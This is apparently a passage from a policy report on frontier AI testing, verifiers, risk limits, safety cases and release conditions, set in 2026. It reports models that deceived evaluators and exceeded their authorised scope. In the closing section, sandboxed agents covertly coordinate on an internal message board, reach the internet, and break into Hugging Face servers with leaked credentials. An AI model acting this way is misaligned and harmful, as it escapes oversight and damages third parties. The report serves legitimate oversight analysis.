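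The public learned of this because METR had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Government testers

AISI has the longest public record of the government testers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. It publishes many of its findings, including unflattering ones about itself. But it depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and did not submit it to AISI beforehand. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

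In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. CAISI and AISI can still test a publicly available model, as they did in July when they examined the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. But without the developer's help, they generally have to wait until a model is released, and they often have to test it with its filters on.

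The NSA helps write the classified cyber test and also decides which models meet the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who know the field, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

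That proposal is sensible, but it would add work to a review that the June executive order limits to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may already be too short to find the risks. It also says that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves the resources for testing unclear.

Unlike the others, the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, because it is part of the European Commission, which now has that legal power. But the power doesn't guarantee that the office will have people who can test a model as well as its developer can.

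### Outside evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), such evaluators need both expertise in how evaluations go wrong and independence from the developer, which rules out holding equity in it.

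METR's first large assessment under close access concerned the pace of Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. So few people learned a lot, but the assessment covered only one question at one company and took almost three times the length of the federal review window.

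In September, before that assessment came out, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

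METR's later findings suggest that it would not simply approve whatever Anthropic wrote. But METR still lacks a bank examiner's authority, because Anthropic could end its access at any time, while a bank can't dismiss examiners when it dislikes their report. The comparison with banking works only if a law gives the evaluator that authority.

### Licensed verifiers and who chooses them

The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time and would continuously assess the developer's safeguards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The verifier could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for all of it, and the bill would prohibit material misrepresentations in the verifier's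 reports.

This solves the problem of access, but "retain" means the developer picks and pays its verifier. Very few companies spend enough on AI to fall into this tier, so a verifier that lost one client could lose a large part of its income. The ban on misrepresentation would deter lying but do little about a verifier that gave its client the benefit of every doubt, which is the more likely failure when the evidence is this ambiguous. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on verifiers' independence from the industry. That might reveal a problem, but only after some years of lenient assessments.

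One remedy, proposed in November 2026, is for the government to assign the verifiers. The developer would still pay, ideally through a fee to the government, but it couldn't shop for a lenient verifier or dismiss a strict one. This is clearly better than letting the client choose, and Congress could add it with few other changes to the bill. But it wouldn't increase the number of qualified people, and many of them have worked at the companies or hope to. An administration could also misuse the power to favour or punish a particular company. Randomly assigning licensed verifiers for a fixed term would limit both kinds of pressure. CAISI could also repeat a sample of each verifier's tests, which would give verifiers a reason to be careful, whoever chose them.

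The table compares the testers as they stood in December 2026, with the licensed verifiers as the bill describes them.

| Tester | How it gets access | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access | The developer | Judges its own product |
| AISI | By agreement | British government | Developers can decline |
| CAISI | By agreement | US government | Developers can decline; little duty to publish |
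| NSA | Developers volunteer models | US government | Helps write the standard and then applies it |
| EU AI Office | Can demand it by law | EU | Has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | By agreement, close to an employee's | METR takes no payment from Anthropic | Anthropic can end the access |
| Licensed verifier | Would have it by law | The developer | The developer chooses it |

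### How much of the result to publish

Test results can help attackers and sometimes competitors. The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic, including what Anthropic may redact, have changed with experience. For an earlier review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In October Anthropic gave up the veto and promised to limit redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. But it could redact any non-public information from the assessment of its research pace published in November, which was heavily redacted.

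METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew roughly how much they were taking on trust. A law could require every tester to disclose at least this much, along with the model version, the number of runs and the computing budget, none of which would help someone build a weapon. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish their yearly audit reports with redactions. Trahan's office describes no similar duty for the verifiers' assessments, though these would contain the more important judgment.

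## How safe is safe enough: risk limits and safety cases

A regulator that knew exactly what a model could do would still have to decide whether to allow its release. That decision depends on how much harm the release is likely to cause and how much harm the public should accept in return for the model's benefits.

### From ability to expected harm

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, accounts for the safeguards around a model, who can use it, and how well society could withstand an attack.

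The simplest measure of risk is expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1-in-1,000 chance per year of killing 50,000 people has an expected harm of 50 deaths a year, the same as an accident that is certain to happen every year and kills 50. Many regulators treat the two differently and set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. A company with one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology can't tell whether they are equally strict, and may be accepting a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. Risk thresholds let it compare the two in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year.

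A standard needs a risk threshold because every capability threshold assumes one. A developer that allows a model to give novices slight but not significant help with a pathogen has decided that the harm from slight help is tolerable. If the developer has never written that judgment down or quantified it, others will find it difficult to dispute.

### Limits in other industries

Older industries have written such numbers down. The aviation figure below, the British limits on individual deaths, and both limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people come from Koessler and colleagues' survey. The 50-death criterion comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it makes decisions. The core-damage figure is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission benchmark.

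| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK industrial hazards | One accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 per year |
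| UK transport of dangerous substances | One accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | One accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion per year; acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

The last two rows concern accidents of the same size, yet the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Anyone who borrows a number for AI is therefore adopting somebody else's political judgment, and those judgments vary widely.

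Two limits, as in the British rows, create three zones. In the top zone, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the bottom zone, following established good practice is usually enough. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. British regulators call this reducing the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

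HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, gave figures for "grossly disproportionate". It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and cited a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

Suppose a safeguard halves a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the catastrophe would kill 50 people, the safeguard saves an average of 0.0025 lives a year, and HSE's figures would justify spending at most about £41,000 a year on it. If the catastrophe would be a pandemic that kills ten million people, the safeguard saves an average of 500 lives a year and would justify spending about £8 billion. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has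 a computing overhead of about 20%. That would be far too expensive if the worst case were the 50-death accident, but probably good value if it were the pandemic. A rule that puts everything above 50 deaths into one category can't distinguish between the two cases.

### The British criterion applied to 50 models

The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at almost the same level of harm as HSE. The threshold, like the one in California's law, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or more than $1 billion of damage. But the definition requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk and gives no probability, so a regulator would have to find one elsewhere.

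Suppose Congress adopted the British figure as a limit for the whole industry, and that the law covered 50 models. Divided equally, the limit for each would be

$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{250{,}000},$$

or four in a million per year. That is close to what aviation already demands. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, at one chance in a billion per hour, has a yearly allowance of three in a million.

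HSE's inspectors, however, applied the criterion to one site at a time. If every model got the full 1 in 5,000, the 50 together could cause such an accident about once a century and still comply. Sharing one limit makes more sense for AI because an attack planned with any of the 50 models could hit anyone, whereas people who live near a chemical plant are usually exposed to that plant and perhaps a few others. But each new model would then reduce the allowance of all the others, so a regulator would probably have to fix the shares in advance.

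Koessler and colleagues describe a similar choice by the American agency that licenses rocket launches. The agency used to set separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. This kept the total about the same and made licensing simpler.

A track record could not come close to establishing a yearly accident rate as low as four in a million. By the rule used earlier for clean test runs, showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below $4 \times 10^{-6}$ takes about $3 / (4 \times 10^{-6}) = 750{,}000$ model-years without an accident, or 15,000 years for fifty models.

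Aircraft engineers can't wait for such a record either, so they measure how often individual parts fail and then build in backups. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the plane crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash in any given hour is $(1/1{,}000)^3$, or one in a billion. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and engineers work hard to keep them independent, for instance by separating the wiring.

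An AI model's refusals, filters and monitoring are much less independent than they look. An attacker who finds a phrasing that gets past the refusals will keep adjusting it until it gets past the filters too. No one has a stable failure rate for each layer either, because new tricks spread and each new model is different.

Nuclear engineers have decades of data on valves and pumps, but accidents have still surprised them. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American benchmark of one per 10,000, though many of those reactors were never subject to it.

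### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions. They propose using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first chooses the limit. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's capability to harm, and works backwards to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

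With invented numbers, suppose the limit on additional risk from biological attacks by novices is 1 in 10,000 per year. Intelligence agencies expect two attempts a year, and tests suggest that the developer's filters stop nine would-be attackers in ten from getting help. If $x$ is the amount by which the model's help raises an attempt's chance of success, then

$$2 \times 0.1 \times x = \frac{1}{10{,}000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{2{,}000}.$$

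A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if its help raises a novice group's chance of success by 1 in 2,000. No laboratory study with volunteers could detect such a small change. A study might detect a gain of 10 or 20 percentage points on one harmless task, but someone would then have to estimate how much that gain raises the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Still, the calculation makes every assumption explicit, so a critic who expects ten attempts a year can use that number instead and see that the threshold should be five times stricter.

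Neither companies nor governments can calculate the risk alone. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who wants to attack and how capable those attackers are.

The developer also needs a baseline for measuring risk, as it does for a capability threshold. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that the model causes. But if companies may include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release, each can justify releasing a dangerous model by predicting that the others will do the same.

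Koessler and colleagues propose that risk estimates also inform individual releases, as one consideration among several. A company that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They would rely more on the estimates if these improved. They see regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

This is a sensible compromise, though it may let a company treat an alarming estimate as just one consideration and release the model anyway. That would be much harder if the company needed a regulator's permission whenever an estimate exceeded the limit, an option Koessler and colleagues mention.

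### Extinction and the limits of estimation

HSE's inspectors extended the 50-death criterion to accidents of other sizes by assuming that an accident that kills ten times as many people should be a tenth as frequent. This gives 1 in 50,000 per year for 500 deaths. Applied to the death of all eight billion people, which HSE never considered, the same rule gives 1 in 800 billion per year.

Some AI researchers want extremely strict limits on extinction risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that society should demand far better odds against extinction than it does against a nuclear meltdown. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, as physicists before the first atomic test calculated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. The moral case for strictness is strong, because extinction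 would prevent all later generations from existing and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

A limit of 1 in 800 billion is useless in practice, though. It is lower than the risk from asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which hit the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years. No evidence could show that a developer had met such a limit, so it would amount to a ban on any model for which extinction was a serious possibility, and a legislature that wants a ban should enact one openly.

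Current risk estimates are far above these limits. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%. Even the lower figure is about 1 in 20,000 per year, tens of millions of times the extrapolated limit. Individual researchers' estimates range from far below 1% to above 90%, and there is no accident record to check them against.

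When estimates vary this much, a company can almost always find a respectable expert whose number suits it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may give artificially low estimates "an added veneer of plausibility". Among other remedies, they suggest asking different assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and then releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

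The remaining objection is that a number like four in a million is falsely precise, because it looks like a measurement but is mostly judgment. Nuclear regulators heard the same complaint decades ago. HSE acknowledged that many experts thought such risks were too uncertain to quantify and too hard for the public to understand, but held that people should have an accurate account of industrial risks anyway. It also required operators to follow authoritative good practice whatever their risk estimates showed, which guarded against errors in those estimates. An AI standard could easily copy that rule. A developer would have to secure its weights and monitor its agents even if it calculated that the risk was acceptable without those measures.

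### Three legal tests of acceptable risk

None of the leading laws or bills sets a numerical limit. They use verbal tests, and these differ greatly in strictness.

The standard in the FRONTIER Act is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The definition covers models that a developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

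This test would be very lenient towards a valuable model. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year, and the verifier values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use. An accident that killed 50 people would cost $500 million, so the model would pass even if one happened every year. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, so the model would pass as long as the yearly chance was below 1 in 100. HSE's criterion, extended in the same way as before, would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million.

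A strict verifier could count only the benefits that the new model adds beyond those of models already on sale. If these were worth $1 billion a year, the permitted chance of the pandemic would fall to 1 in 10,000. The definition doesn't specify which benefits count, and it doesn't account for the fact that the people who gain from a model may not be the ones it endangers.

The test also applies to few companies, because only the licensed verifiers of "very large" developers would use it. Developers classed only as "large" have to publish their own "risk thresholds", but the bill describes these as a way to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability, so in practice they would be capability thresholds.

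In Europe, the AI Act requires the Code of Practice to make risk measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. Under the Code, a developer sets criteria for each systemic risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, and may go ahead only if it is. The model's benefits can't simply outweigh the danger, as they can under the American test. The margin at least forces the developer to consider how wrong its evidence might be, though the developer chooses both the margin and the criteria.

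The strictest test would make the developer prove that its model is safe, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. In a company post reported in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI suggested a similar rule for the industry, under which developers would have to show at each successive threshold that they had adequate safeguards before building anything more capable. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

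| Test | Who judges | When the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act) | A licensed verifier, for very large developers only | The verifier's choice of method largely settles it |
| Risk is acceptable with a margin (EU Code) | The developer, though the Commission can challenge it | The developer needs a wider margin, which it chooses |
| Proof of safety | A regulator | The developer may not go ahead |

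The last column matters most because evidence about frontier models is usually inconclusive. If experts' estimates of a model's yearly chance of catastrophe range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, whoever bears the burden of proof is likely to lose. The FRONTIER Act puts that burden on the government in emergencies. If a developer contested an emergency order at a hearing, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

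A literal requirement to prove safety would block nearly every frontier model, including useful ones that would never have hurt anyone. Weighing benefits against risk avoids that, but lets large enough profits justify almost any risk. Britain's three zones combine the two approaches more sensibly, because benefits and costs count in the middle zone but can't justify a risk in the top one. Congress could add a similar limit on risk to the FRONTIER Act, at least for accidents that would kill thousands of people, and require the developer to show that its model stays below it.

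### How a safety case works

To show this, the developer would need a safety case. British nuclear regulators introduced the method formally in 1965, and it has since spread to aircraft, railways, hospitals and high-rise buildings. A safety case applies only to the context it was written for, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so one for vetted customers doesn't cover public access.

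Osprey, the invented model from the start of the report, had a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for an attack that does a billion dollars of damage. Its developer estimated the risk at 1 in 20,000 if only vetted customers could use the model. A much simplified safety case for that estimate might run as follows.

1. **Claim.** With access limited to vetted teams, the yearly chance of such an attack is below 1 in 10,000.
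2. **Argument.** Customers are trustworthy, so an attack requires a criminal to take over a customer's account, attempt something on that scale, escape the monitoring, and succeed.
3. **Evidence.** Security records suggest one stolen account every two years. Police data suggest that 1 thief in 50 would attempt a large attack. In tests, the monitoring missed 1 attack in 10. Outside experts think 1 undetected attempt in 20 would do a billion dollars of damage. The result is $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00005$, or 1 in 20,000.
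4. **Rebuttal.** A reviewer notices that the monitoring tests used only attacks the developer already knew about. Thieves skilled enough to steal an account are also better than average at hiding. The reviewer thinks the monitoring would miss half of their attacks, which raises the chance to 1 in 4,000 and breaks the limit.
5. **Response.** The developer makes every customer log in with a physical security key. It expects this to cut thefts to one every ten years, which brings the estimate back to 1 in 20,000.

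The reviewer's objection led to better security, which is the best reason to require safety cases. The final number is much less reliable. If each of the four original estimates were too low by a factor of three, the true chance would be $3^4 = 81$ times higher, or about 1 in 250. The estimates could easily be off by that much when the evidence is a few years of security records and a survey of experts.

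A worse problem is that the argument covers only stolen accounts. It leaves out dishonest customers, theft of the weights, and the possibility that Osprey attacks somebody on its own initiative. Even a flawless argument about stolen accounts would not rule out harm from these other sources.

Another failure is what safety engineers call "paper safety", where people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made and reviewers rubber-stamp it. Feakins and colleagues think frontier AI is at risk of this because most work on AI safety cases concentrates on release. Developers build a model, look for problems, and argue that it is safe because they didn't find any. In aviation, by contrast, a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument.

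They would start the case before training and keep it up to date until the developer retires the model. For biological weapons, it would cover filtering dangerous material out of the training data, then safeguards at release, then monitoring of use. They also criticise an earlier sketch of a cyber safety case for putting evidence directly beneath a claim, without any argument connecting them. That argument matters because failing a hacking test is evidence that a model can't carry out a serious attack only if someone explains why the test was hard enough and how we know the model was trying.

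Others doubt that safety cases help. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they are bad for people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He has a point, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. Paying somebody else to attack the argument is a partial remedy.

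### OpenAI's safety cases and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has adopted a version of that remedy. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Starting with training partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection.

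*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it, separately estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to that report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, OpenAI is to pause every run that depends on it.

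By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. An individual veto is a strong check because one worried executive can stop a run. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell how much risk would lead any of them to use it.

On the day it published the training guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds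 that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

On this evidence, the decision was right, but it was costly. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. No American law required OpenAI to make this decision. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the model might well have passed the bill's test, because the benefits of a leading model are large and nobody could have convincingly quantified the harm from its deceptiveness.

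*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that no private company should be making this decision. Companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market, and those trailing have even more reason to ignore a warning. OpenAI also plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and the public has to take its word that it will fix the problems first.

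OpenAI's one real advantage over any regulator was that it had the test results and could act on them at once. A regulator could have acted only if OpenAI had shared the results, and would then have needed its own standard for judging them. OpenAI has not published the scores that GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed to pass. If the model only had to do no worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, the standard was low, because GPT-6 Astra had itself launched unsanctioned attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

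## Conditions on release and on use inside the company

Most models warrant conditions on release rather than an outright refusal. A regulator can limit who gets a model and when, require the developer to monitor for misuse and block it, and set rules for securing the model's weights. It can also regulate how a company uses a model before anyone outside has access, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that this matters at least as much as regulating release.

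### Staged release and vetted users

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and with the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. It also runs two programmes for vetted users: Daybreak for people who defend computer systems and Rosalind for life scientists, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safety document.

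A small first stage is good at exposing faults in the model itself. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 300 runs would almost certainly miss it. A thousand early users who each give it 20 tasks a day would produce 20,000 tasks a day, so the fault should turn up about every five days if someone is monitoring for it. With ten million users working at the same rate, it would happen about 2,000 times a day.

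The first stage reveals much less about misuse, because vetted users are the least likely to attempt it. Vetting reduces misuse more directly, by keeping the dangerous functions away from most criminals while defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses. That head start is temporary, and OpenAI itself expects, in its cybersecurity action plan, that advanced hacking ability won't stay with a few American companies for long.

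Vetting can also leave out people who urgently need access. SmarterX reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, guardrails on the first commercial models it tried blocked the analysis. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but a company needs that access before it is attacked. A rule on vetted release could give developers a deadline for deciding applications from companies that run important systems.

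### Blocking misuse and watching for it

Once the public has access, the developer relies on refusals and filters. These have improved, but attackers still get past them. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, according to Transformer, meaning tricks that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Its successor Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its hacking restrictions. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten tries would be

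$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%.$$

If the developer closed the account after three tries, the chance would fall to about 23%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, but the example shows why a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety unless the regulator also knows how many tries people get. Identity checks matter too, because closing an account does little if the attacker can open a new one in five minutes.

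Monitoring after release can catch what the filters miss. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for customers involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or copying the model's abilities. The agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps against someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Monitoring works better when the misuse is slow. Making a pathogen takes weeks of laboratory work, during which an investigator might notice the pattern, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over the institute's hardest test network.

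### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without filters, monitoring or account bans. The usual scale for protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to keep out.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
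|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged that reaching the top level of its security scale would take years of investment and probably help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind's safety framework ties its thresholds to this scale and sets higher levels for models that could automate AI research than for those that could help with weapons. The EU's Code of Practice calls for protection against at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly level 3. The code exempts models less capable than one the public can already download, since there is little point in guarding them.

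Security measures against weight theft are hard to evaluate because a competent thief leaves few traces. A regulator can get better evidence by paying a team to attempt a theft than by reviewing a list of the measures. The team should now include AI agents. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so a developer also has to protect weights from the models it is testing.

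### Open-weight models

Staged access, monitoring and shutdown depend on the developer's control of the servers, so they stop working once the developer publishes the weights. People who have the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one graphics processor for less than $200.

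Removing dangerous material before training has a longer-lasting effect. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, and their models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. But the models could use the same information if it was in the prompt, so filtering would hinder an attacker with good documents less. Filtering would also be harder to apply to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill.

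A check before open release has to assume that someone will remove every safeguard and train the model for harm. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that they still fell short of the High capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A rule could require every covered developer to run this kind of test and have an outside tester repeat it.

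The case for strict limits is that mistakes can't be undone and rivals catch up quickly. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026. If open-weight models stay about four months behind on dangerous abilities, as they have on general benchmarks, anyone could download a model that hacks comparably well in early 2027. Companies and governments would have until then to repair their software.

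The opposing argument is that an American rule against publishing weights wouldn't stop Chinese competitors such as Moonshot. Customers who wanted an open model would use a Chinese one, and American researchers would lose the chance to study the internals of domestic models. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 is strong evidence for the argument from access, because the company needed a capable model that nobody else could switch off or restrict. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models, since vetted access to a closed model would have met the same need.

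Governments have some influence over foreign models even after release. A model with a trillion parameters is too large for an ordinary computer, so most users rent servers to run it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require these hosting services, as well as developers and businesses that deploy models, to secure their systems. A hosting rule could also require monitoring for large-scale attacks, but it would miss states and criminal groups with their own hardware, who are among the most worrying users. Even so, strict worst-case tests for domestic models combined with duties on hosts would be better than leaving open models unregulated because some are foreign.

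### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

All these conditions take effect when outsiders get the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, warned that the most capable systems may spend a long time inside companies first, with access to the code and computers used to build their successors. It proposed written rules on who may use such a model and for what, with internal oversight of those decisions. Fifteen months later, models never available to outsiders caused the best-known AI incident so far.

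OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May, when OpenAI was training research models in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could still install software through an internal service, and on 12 May one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. The service gradually became a message board, and on 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the trouble that followed. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

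Those tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. By 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks had built a new message board and started looking for answers elsewhere. They found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed on the internet. They used these and some previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data.

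The research groups METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated together and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. Some agents called the attack unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after a fellow agent wrote "GO". Many already had the answer they were supposed to find but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the scoring program would require more proof, so days of intrusion gained them nothing.

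Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and reported no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

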